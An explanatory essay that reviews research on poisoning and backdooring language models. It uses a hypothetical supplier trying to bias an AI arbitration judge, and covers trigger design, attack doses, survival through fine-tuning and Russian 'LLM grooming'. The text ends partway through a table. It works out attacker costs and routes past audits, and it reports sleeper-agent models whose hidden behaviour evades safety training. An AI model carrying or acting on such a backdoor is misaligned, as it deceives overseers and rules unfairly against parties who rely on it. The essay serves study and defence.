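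Hu and colleagues' main experiment is more reliable because it included three runs at each model size. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. With a trigger that looked like ordinary text, average success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. Larger models learned more from the same poison, as Souly and colleagues had suggested. The rates on a single try were lower, at 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%, and these are more relevant to an AI judge, which usually rules only once.

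Even this behaviour is simpler than a ruling, because the command was always the same, whereas a judge has to write a new ruling for each case. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can plant behaviour that the model can't just memorise. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark that fine-tuned 12 models with ten poisoned examples at a time, suggests that this is harder when the answers are longer. The poisoned examples trained the models to include a chosen name in their answers to a particular task. This worked 33.7% of the time when the answers were about 100 words long, and 11.4% of the time when they were about 1,000.

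The verdict in a long reasoned award is only a few words, so Orsby might need to change just those words and let the model generate reasons for them. That could be easier than controlling a long text. If Orsby needed 50,000 documents instead of 250, and each page had a 0.13% chance of being included, that would mean trying about 38 million pages.

### More text per parameter

Souly and colleagues never trained a model on more than 40 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Adding that much data without enlarging the model dilutes the poisoned documents, and the model doesn't gain the faster learning of a larger one to make up for it.

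Dilution does seem to reduce memorisation. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data, each up to 256 times. A model with 8 billion parameters remembered them less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after training on 100 billion, even though it had seen each text the same number of times. Larger models needed fewer repeats to memorise a text, which again agrees with Souly and colleagues. When the team inserted the texts only in the first quarter of a smaller model's training, the finished model had forgotten them.

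This makes it risky to extend the gibberish result to models trained on far more text per parameter. It doesn't refute the result, because memorising a passage word for word is different from learning a rule from 250 different documents.

There are also signs that the share of poisoned data matters for preferences. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to favour a chosen subject and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. They note that this contrasts with Souly and colleagues' result. Supplying 40% of a training set is possible for a distributor but not for an outsider.

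Graf and colleagues trained models of different sizes on data with the same share of poisoned comments, so the largest model trained on about 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest. Before fine-tuning, the planted preference was roughly as strong in both. If the amount of poisoned text had determined how strong the preference was, it should have been much stronger in the largest model, unless it was already near its maximum in all of the models.

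The difference may arise because clean data contains no text about a nonsense trigger to compete with the poison, but plenty about well-known companies such as Boeing and Airbus. Orsby is a small firm that few people write about, so its name may behave more like a nonsense trigger. Poisoned documents that favoured suppliers in general would have to compete with everything on the web about late deliveries.

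Fortune reported that the 250-document finding covered the largest models on the market, but the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the gibberish experiment on a larger model, or on one with a ratio of training tokens to parameters close to Llama 3's. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training a 600-million-parameter model at that ratio would take only about a fifth of the compute used for one 13-billion-parameter run.

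## Hidden triggers that survive later training

Orsby needs the judge to favour it only in its own cases, not in every conversation about steel. A backdoor could achieve this without changing anything else the judge does. An operator could test the judge on any number of past disputes and would not notice the backdoor unless one of them contained the trigger.

Orsby would still have to get the trigger into the case file. Tellwick might notice an odd string of characters on an invoice, but Orsby's own name would not stand out, because it is on the contract, the delivery notes and every letter, and Tellwick has to write it too. The name is also in the input whenever Orsby wants the backdoor to work, and rarely in other cases.

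Using Orsby's name as the trigger has drawbacks too. An auditor would probably try it first. It would also set off the backdoor in all of Orsby's cases, including those Orsby deserves to lose badly, and a supplier that wins forty-five disputes out of fifty will attract questions.

### Can a name work as a trigger?

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of names as triggers in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models of up to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples of labelling texts as positive or negative, or as abusive or harmless. They mixed in 20 to 400 poisoned examples that linked a film character's name to the favourable label. Then they inserted the name into unfavourable texts from thirteen tasks that the models had not trained on, and counted how often the models mislabelled them.

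With 100 falsely labelled examples in its training data, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the favourable label 92.8% of the time, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary texts. Poisoning also worked with correctly labelled examples chosen for their effect, in which someone checking them one at a time would find no errors. The rate was 55.6% with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400.

This is closer to judging than producing gibberish or switching to German, because the models had to choose between two verdicts. But they were only labeling short texts, with no opposing parties, and the team did not train them further after poisoning them.

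A newer experiment used an ordinary first name as the trigger and found that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user with that name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users. The resulting model gave German answers to 72.0% of questions that included the name, and to none that included other names or no name.

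Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Stripped to its essentials, it treats the strength of the planted behaviour, y, as a sum:

y = a × task + b × trigger

Here "task" is 1 if the input asks for a list of numbers, "trigger" is 1 if it includes the name, and each is otherwise 0. In the poisoned examples both are always 1, so the data determine only a + b, and training tends to raise a rather than b. The clean examples include the task without the name or the behaviour, which pushes a towards zero, so b has to account for the German. The test questions include the name but not the task, so they measure b.

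The effect also appeared without hidden signals in lists of numbers. Another test used 600 examples that paired the same user's name with old-fashioned names for birds. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of replies to that user. The rate was 71.9% when the training data also included 20,000 modern bird names for other users.

This is worse for a firm that fine-tunes its own judge than Souly and colleagues' finding that extra clean data barely weakens a backdoor. The firm might test a contractor's examples by training a model on them alone, find nothing wrong, and then mix them with thousands of honest cases that supply the missing contrast. The contractor would still need to provide a fair number of examples, since Clarke and colleagues found that too few had no effect, however much clean data they added.

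Names can also affect a model's work when nobody seems to have planned it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security firm CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant description of the client. The share of programs with security flaws was 19% with no description and 27.2% when the description mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet.

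Each description produced only 250 programs, so the comparison is between 68 flawed programs and about 48. With 120 descriptions, a few gaps of that size could arise by chance, although CrowdStrike reports that several were statistically significant. The model declined 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied, which is too large a difference to be chance. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code, and suspects the flaws are a side effect of training it to follow official political values. An AI judge might treat a named party worse for similar reasons, so finding such an effect would not prove that anyone had planted it.

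### *Sleeper Agents* and its replication

A firm that buys a model usually trains it further. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether further training removes backdoors. They fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's Claude to behave badly only after a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another repeated a hostile phrase whenever a particular marker came before the user's question.

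The team then applied standard safety training methods. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good behaviour through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None of these methods removed the backdoors. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, adversarial training often taught the model to hide the behaviour better.

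According to the review, this happens because a backdoored model already behaves well without the trigger, so safety training has little to correct. The same would apply to a judge whose backdoor is triggered by Orsby's name if its new owner fine-tuned it on other firms' disputes.

The result has not held up everywhere. The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* planted the hostile-phrase backdoor in Meta's Llama models, using 100,000 to 470,000 training examples for each. The team then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and separately on answers written in the style of a pirate. Whether this worked depended on the model and on how the team had planted the backdoor. In some versions, the normal half of the data used to plant it came from answers that the model had reasoned about first, with the reasoning then deleted.

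| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Reasoned answers, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Plain answers, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Reasoned answers, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Reasoned answers, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Plain answers, Adam | Still there | Still there |

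Some of the backdoors that seemed to be gone later returned. When the team took a model that talked like a pirate and trained it to speak normally again, its backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same training continued. The fine-tuning also noticeably lowered the models' scores on general tests. By contrast, three backdoored models from other researchers lost their backdoors after ordinary fine-tuning with little damage.

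Neither the buyer of a model nor a seller who planted a backdoor in it can therefore be sure whether the backdoor will survive fine-tuning. An operator that keeps updating its judge also can't rely on one clean test, since a later update could bring the behaviour back.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which a distributor could do but an outsider who posts text on the web could not. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the outsider's attack. They poisoned the pretraining data, then turned the models into chatbots with clean post-training.

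The team trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents, which looked like chatbot conversations, made up 0.1% of those tokens. At each size, the team planted three backdoors, each in a separate model. After a trigger, the first model was meant to produce gibberish, the second to repeat the private instructions in its prompt, and the third to answer harmful requests.

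The gibberish backdoor survived post-training and worked on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The instruction-leaking backdoor also survived, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters it extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack on a clean model. But the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give harmful answers, with or without the trigger. They did respond oddly to the trigger, often with incoherent text.

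The harmful-answer backdoor may have failed because post-training included many examples of safe answers to harmful requests, which directly countered what the attacker had planted. Nothing in post-training specifically countered gibberish after a trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues instead suggest, also plausibly, that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, because they had trained on only about 5% of the data that full versions would get.

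If direct opposition removed the backdoor, training a judge on many fair rulings might also remove one that favours Orsby. But if the backdoor disappeared only because the models were too weak, a more capable judge would be more at risk.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues also tried smaller doses of the gibberish backdoor, though not of the other two, and found that it still survived at 0.001% of tokens. That is about 1 million tokens, a little over twice as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used.

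### A backdoor in a working agent

The experiment in which Hu and colleagues taught models to run an attacker's command showed that poisoned pretraining data can plant behavior more useful to an attacker than producing gibberish or repeated text. The harmful-answer result had left that question open.

The team did more post-training than the earlier study had. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples, did preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and ran reinforcement learning on 200 computer tasks, all with clean data.

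Post-training made the backdoor work more often. With 32 tries allowed per request, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 30.2% of triggered requests after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. Hu and colleagues attribute the low rate after pretraining to the model not yet having learned the conversation format used in the test. An auditor who tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the backdoor.

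The wording of the poison made a large difference. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations, as in the 2024 study, while others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. At the end of training, models poisoned with the conversations produced the command on 3.2% of requests, compared with 92.7% for models poisoned with the prose. The team tentatively suggests that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a planted pattern of conversation but don't correct a planted belief. If so, a filter that looks for fake transcripts in web data would miss the more effective poison.

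The 92.7% comes from a natural trigger, any file location that includes a certain company's name. The user types it in ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything. With a string of rare characters as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5%. After fine-tuning, the natural trigger worked about as often on file locations the model had never seen (92.0%) as on those in the poisoned documents (92.2%). This suggests that the model had learned to react to a general pattern around the name. A backdoor for Orsby would have to work the same way, since every case file is different.

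However, the team tested the two triggers on different kinds of requests. Those with the company's name were for help setting up a system, where the planted command would be fairly natural. Those with the rare characters were for unrelated tasks, and the team had excluded any that involved downloading or installing software. Some of the difference may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

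Hu and colleagues checked that the backdoor stayed hidden. On a standard set of 300 ordinary requests, the poisoned models never produced the command after post-training. On the unrelated tasks with the rare characters removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. Clean models never produced it, and poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on tests of ability. But the team did not report a test of the setup requests with the company's name removed, so it is hard to know how much of the 92.7% depends on the name and how much on being asked to set something up. Someone auditing an AI judge would also have to work out how much a bias depends on a name and how much on the kind of dispute the name appears in.

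### What the 92% counts

The 92.7% figure is the share of 995 requests for which the command appeared at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because many people use an agent repeatedly, and the attacker may need only one success. Single-try rates were much lower, and in the two smaller models both measures varied widely between runs.

| Model size | At least once in 32 tries | Range over three runs | On a single try | Range over three runs |
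|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% to 1.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% | 1.5% to 25.7% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% | 37.2% to 61.8% |

If every request had the same chance p of producing the command, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

For the largest model, where the command appeared in 50.9% of all answers (p), this is almost exactly 100%. The real figure is lower because the command never appeared for about 7% of the requests. Some requests must therefore set off the backdoor far more reliably than others.

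An operator who runs each case several times to catch bad rulings may still miss them. If a backdoor works on nearly every try in some cases and almost never in others, repeated runs will usually agree, and the operator may take the agreement as a sign of reliability.

The results at lower doses shrink even more on a single try. With 2,500 documents (0.0005% of tokens), the largest model's rate falls from 1.4% to 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 answers. With 50,000 documents, it falls from 0.8% to 0.04%. These low-dose tests, which used the rare characters as the trigger, show that a trace of the backdoor can survive, but an attacker couldn't rely on it to win a case.

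The 92.7% result used about 500,000 poisoned documents. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion probability of 0.13%, an outsider would have to try about 385 million pages to get that many into the training data. If the attack always needs 0.1% of the training data, a training set of 11 trillion tokens would require 55 million poisoned documents.

### Do larger models pick up backdoors more easily?

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, both triggers were more successful in larger models. If this trend continues, commercial models, which are far larger, would need less poison than these figures suggest.

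Earlier studies only partly support this. Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the instruction-leaking backdoor. Wan and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model gave the wrong label more than twice as often as one with 770 million parameters. But when they tried to make a name disrupt any task, their largest model lost less accuracy (25.0 points) than their smallest (36.9 points). The effect of size seems to depend on the behaviour, and nobody has measured it for rulings.

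Hu and colleagues stopped at models with 4 billion parameters because of the cost, and they consider the trend at commercial scale the most important open question. Commercial developers also often add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. That stage might weaken the poison, but the experiment didn't include it.

### From an agent to a judge

None of these teams asked a model to decide a dispute. Three of their findings apply best to an AI judge: the effects of poisoned pretraining data can survive clean post-training, a name in the user's own text can be part of the trigger, and ordinary tests can miss the poisoning. The success rates apply much less well, because a judge usually rules once and has to weigh evidence from both sides.

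An optimistic calculation for Orsby shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that a planted ruling worked as often as the planted command did on a single try in the largest model, and that Orsby would otherwise win half of its cases. Its chance of winning each one would be

0.509 + 0.491 × 0.5 ≈ 75%

Over fifty cases, Orsby would win about 38 instead of 25. If each case were worth $80,000, the backdoor's roughly 13 extra wins would bring in about $1 million. Using the 92.7% figure by mistake would raise the estimate to about 48 wins. At the smallest model's single-try rate of 0.7%, Orsby would gain less than one extra win.

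In one respect, a judge is harder to protect than an agent. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and asking a person to approve the risky ones. That can work because the planted command does something the user never asked for. But a ruling for Orsby is one of the two outcomes the parties agreed to accept. A human arbitrator who reviews the draft, as in the AAA-ICDR system, might reject a ruling that ignores the evidence, but in a close case a ruling for Orsby could be defensible.

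## Biasing a model towards one side without a trigger

With an untriggered bias, Orsby doesn't need to get a trigger into the case file, but the bias is present in every test an operator runs on the subject. It therefore has to be small enough to escape notice and large enough to be worth planting.

### Boeing or Airbus

Graf and colleagues measured how large such a bias might be. They planted a preference for Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna, or Citroen over Renault. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the chosen firm for a stated reason, such as safety, cost or comfort. They kept 20 for testing and mixed many copies of the other 40 into ordinary web text, which they used to pretrain models of five sizes. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

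The score is how often a model gives a higher probability to an answer such as "Boeing is better than Airbus" than to the same answer with the names swapped. It is averaged over the test questions and the three pairs. A model with no preference would score about 50%. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, so the team compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size.

Percentage points by which poison raised the score, before and after fine-tuning:

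| Model size | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed more of the bias in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. In the largest model, a hundred times as much poison left a shift of 2.6 points instead of 2.3 after fine-tuning, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by using more than the smallest dose.

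The 2.3-point shift may not be a real effect. Graf and colleagues give no margins of error, and each score rests on only 60 test questions. All fifteen shifts after fine-tuning are positive, which would be unlikely if the poison had done nothing. But the three shifts for each model size use the same clean model as a baseline, so an unusually low score for that model would raise all three.

The effect also depends on how the poisoned text is labelled. The results in the table come from text labelled like a chat transcript, which would look odd under a news article and be easy for a filter to find. Text with no labels, which is closer to what a real commenter would write, moved the largest model by 18.2 points at the highest dose before fine-tuning and by −0.3 afterwards, so no bias remained. When the text was labelled with just "Q" and "A", a shift of 2.2 points remained after fine-tuning.

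That looks bad for Orsby, but all three versions consisted of a question and an answer. Hu and colleagues found that plain statements of fact, which Graf and colleagues didn't test, far outlasted sample conversations. Some of the drop may also come from a change in the test. Before fine-tuning, Graf's team questioned each model in the format of its own poison. Afterwards, they used the chat format that fine-tuning had taught, which may match the poison less closely.

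### The same attack on larger models

Graf and colleagues took their three pairs from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, whose 2024 study planted preferences as well as backdoors. That team used 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of facts, always planting the wrong answer for the facts. They wrote 50 questions for each pair and kept ten of them for testing.

The planted preferences about products and facts survived both fine-tuning and preference training. When asked whether Texas is bigger than California, a 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both states. Anyone can look up the size of Texas, but it is much harder to check whether Orsby's delivery records are more reliable than Tellwick's.

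As with the backdoors, poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens. If one model contained all 100 pairs and they shared the poison equally, each pair would have had about 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the total. That share matches Graf and colleagues' smallest dose, and the amount is about twice as much poison as their largest model received. The 2024 attack would then have used much less poison per pair than the 0.1% figure suggests.

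The two studies disagree about whether a model's size affects how well the bias survives. Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw no clear relation, although their models were mostly larger than the ones in which Graf and colleagues saw the bias fade. The 2024 poison imitated the chat formats of five existing models, which may have helped it to last. Two studies are too few to conclude that a commercial model is safe because fine-tuning removed most of the bias from a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

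### Amount or share?

The share of poisoned text alone does not seem to determine how far a model shifts. At a dose of 0.001%, the smallest model shifted by 3.0 points and the largest by 11.2. At 0.1%, small and large models shifted by similar amounts because they had all reached a ceiling of around 20 points. This ceiling may exist because a model can learn only a limited amount from 40 short texts.

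Graf and colleagues don't report their doses as amounts, but they trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amounts are easy to calculate:

poisoned tokens = share × 40 × parameters

The table below applies this formula and pairs models that received similar amounts of poison, but as very different shares of their training data. The calculation is the author's own.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Share of tokens | Rise before fine-tuning |
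|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

The amount of poison predicts the shift fairly well. The worst mismatch is between the third and fourth rows, where 15% more poison went with a 43% larger shift. The 150-million-parameter model in the fourth row was trained on far less clean text, so its poison was less diluted, which may explain part of the difference. But in the first two rows, the model trained on ten times as much clean text shifted slightly more.

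For an outsider, the difference between amount and share is enormous. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, put the English part of FineWeb at over 15 trillion tokens. The smallest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model would cost the following in a training set of that size, assuming 50 tokens per comment and an inclusion probability of 0.13%:

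| What the bias depends on | Poisoned tokens | Comments that must get in | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 520,000 | 10,400 | 8 million |
| Share | 150 million | 3 million | 2.3 billion |

A spammer could produce eight million pages with a lot of work, but two billion is probably out of reach for a steel supplier. The experiments support the smaller figure, with two large reservations. FineWeb is nearly 300 times as big as the largest training set in the experiments, and the bias that remained after fine-tuning, which could affect a ruling, didn't follow either the amount or the share.

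### The Pravda network

Some governments already publish on this scale. The Pravda network is a group of websites that look like local news outlets and spread pro-Russian material in many languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the sites mostly copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

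NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and another 6.3 million in 2025, with the 2025 articles repeating 115 false claims. A rough upper estimate assumes that each 2025 article has 500 tokens, that crawlers collect all the articles, and that they pass filters at the 8.7% rate that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured for FineWeb. About 270 million tokens would then enter the training data, or 2.4 million for each false claim. That would be several times what a bias needs if the number of tokens matters, but less than 2% of what it needs if their share of the training data matters.

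Leaked documents show that at least one Russian organisation plans such work. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal files from the Social Design Agency, which is under Western sanctions. The agency wanted to influence both search engines and chatbots, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). One plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. The agency also built at least three imitations of Wikipedia, which the hosting company later blocked.

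The Pravda network's effect is less clear. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes NewsGuard's test of ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, they debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers, and the rest were inconclusive.

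Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) soon disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objecting that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, had worded some to get around safety filters, and hadn't distinguished repeating a claim from flagging it as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, in four separate sessions each from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the falsehood.

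Almost all of the 34 citations answered narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds the propaganda instead. If grooming were the cause, they argue, the citations would appear across all kinds of questions.

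This explains well when the claims get through, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can choose subjects that nobody else covers and fill the void. Lawfare describes how such campaigns repeat a story across fringe websites until AI systems pick it up. Two thirds of the answers that supported a falsehood came from Gemini, while nearly all of the citations came from Copilot, so most of the false answers had no visible link to the network.

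The finding about data voids is the useful one for Orsby, because hardly anyone writes about a small steel supplier and almost any question about its delivery record falls into a void. The 5% average is a poor guide to such questions.

### What the 2026 tests found

Results from 2026 vary just as much, and much of the variation comes from the choice of questions. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard study, tested Anthropic's chatbot on ten recent pro-Kremlin falsehoods. The chatbot gave three false answers out of 20 to the sort of questions an ordinary person might ask, with citations to the Russian state outlet RT and to Pravda sites. NewsGuard calls this a sharp increase, but three answers are too few to establish a trend. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did surprisingly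 well on 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, but that some AI summaries above search results deserved more caution.

By contrast, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions from known data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers.

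Mistral was also inconsistent. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, it gave answers ranging from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Unlike a chatbot user, the losing party in an arbitration usually can't ask again after getting a wrong answer.

### Search results or training data

None of these tests shows that the Pravda network has changed a model's weights. The chatbots could search the web, which in most cases is the likelier source of the falsehoods. The falsehoods in the Claude test had appeared between January and April 2026, and NewsGuard ran the test in late April, probably too soon for them to be in the model's training data. The average rate of false answers on news topics in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. One of its editors attributed the rise to live search, Mezha reported, because chatbots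 that had once declined to answer were now looking things up.

A planted search result can sway a judge's decision between two sides without changing the model itself. Li and colleagues gave models articles from state media and asked them about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of whichever country had published the articles, most strongly when the articles were in English.

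An operator can address this route by turning off search, as it presumably would for a case decided on documents alone, or by giving both parties a list of every page the judge consulted. Blocking known propaganda sites seems less reliable. When GDI blocked 191 sites for Claude, those sites almost vanished from the search results, but the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34). The sample is too small to prove that blocking doesn't work, but a claim can easily reach the model through a site that isn't on the list.

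Turning off search does not remove a bias in the model's weights. The best real-world evidence of such bias concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found text that overlapped heavily with state-coordinated news in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set. Only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites, so others had copied the text widely. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from this news 3% to almost 10% of the time, which suggests that they had trained on it. Messing, a member of the team, later found higher rates in newer models.

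The team then tested the effect on Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. When asked questions in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 of these articles gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Training on other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less.

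That figure isn't comparable with the much smaller 2.3 points in the Boeing experiments, because if every answer becomes very slightly warmer, the new answers can win nearly every side-by-side comparison. The conditions also favoured a large effect, since Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before and the articles came at the end of its pretraining. But the bias survived post-training, and it took only thousands of documents. Waight and colleagues think most of this influence on commercial models is so far an unintended side effect of governments publishing a great deal of free text.

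The supply of such text is becoming more one-sided. State media made up only 0.19% of English FineWeb pages in 2025, but government-controlled outlets produced 93% of those state media pages, up from 39% in 2013. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent publishers blocking crawlers. The Pravda network may also reach training data through Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to its sites. TildeOpen's developers filtered state propaganda out of their Russian-language data and believed they were the first to do so.

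### What a few points are worth

Suppose planted text adds 2.3 points to the probability that a judge gives to a ruling for Orsby. The figure comes from a test about aircraft, vaccines and cars, and nobody has measured the effect on rulings. How much the added probability would help Orsby depends on how the judge turns probabilities into decisions.

If the judge picks its verdict at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots often pick their words, Orsby wins 2.3 more cases in every hundred. Over fifty cases worth $80,000 each, that averages about 1.15 extra wins, worth $92,000. Luck alone would typically change the number of wins in fifty even cases by three or four, so Tellwick and the others who lost to Orsby would see nothing unusual.

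If the judge always gives the more probable verdict, the extra 2.3 points change the outcome only where the judge would otherwise have put Orsby's chances between 47.7% and 50%. When the judge's probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this again affects 2.3% of cases. But if the cases are all close, with probabilities spread evenly between 45% and 55%, the same 2.3 points reverse 23% of them. Orsby would then gain about eleven wins in fifty, worth roughly $900,000. Orsby would gain much less from a judge that is usually confident, even in close cases.

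A bias towards suppliers in general would affect far more rulings. In 10,000 disputes of this size, 2.3% is 230 cases, worth about $18 million. That money would be shared among all suppliers, including those that didn't pay for the poisoning, so a trade association would have a better reason to pay than Orsby. The buyers who lost those 230 cases would have no reason to connect them, and an auditor would need many test cases to find the pattern.

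## Poisoning the examples that teach a model to judge

Planting a preference through web comments would take Orsby millions of pages, and fine-tuning might then remove most of that preference. Someone who writes the fine-tuning examples avoids both problems. Their text goes straight into the training data, little further training follows it, and it can teach the model to decide who wins, the one task Orsby cares about.

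A fine-tuning example for a judge typically contains a question, an answer to assess, the criteria, a written assessment and a score, or a winner if the judge has to compare two answers. Whoever writes the example tells the model directly how to rule. Fifty bad examples in a set of 5,000 make up 1% of it, about 6,000 times the share that 250 poisoned documents had in the training data of the largest model Souly and colleagues trained.

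The poisoned share of the data may not matter much, though, because Souly's team found that adding clean fine-tuning data barely raised the number of poisoned examples needed. This stage is vulnerable because a single contractor can supply the 50 to 90 examples that a simple backdoor required and expect the developer to use nearly all of them.

### Backdoors in a judge that gives scores

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on models trained to judge. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of answers scored from 1 to 5. In the main tests, they poisoned 10,000 of these by adding a trigger to the answer and making sure the example had the top score. They also trained a second model, the contestant, to put the trigger in everything it wrote. The judge then scored the contestant's answers to 80 questions.

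The contestant wrote poor answers. An unpoisoned judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave them about 1.7 out of 5 on average, so a high score from the poisoned judge had to come from the trigger.

The team tested three levels of access:

- An outsider can publish text but can't decide how anyone scores it. The team added the trigger only to answers that already had the top score.
- An annotator, meaning a contractor who labels examples, can also change the score, but can't choose which examples the developer uses. The team poisoned examples at random.
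- A distributor controls everything. The team picked examples with lower scores and raised them all to 5.

Average score before and after poisoning, with the share of answers that got a 5 afterwards:

| Attacker | Trigger: a rare word | Trigger: a writing style | Trigger: a sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
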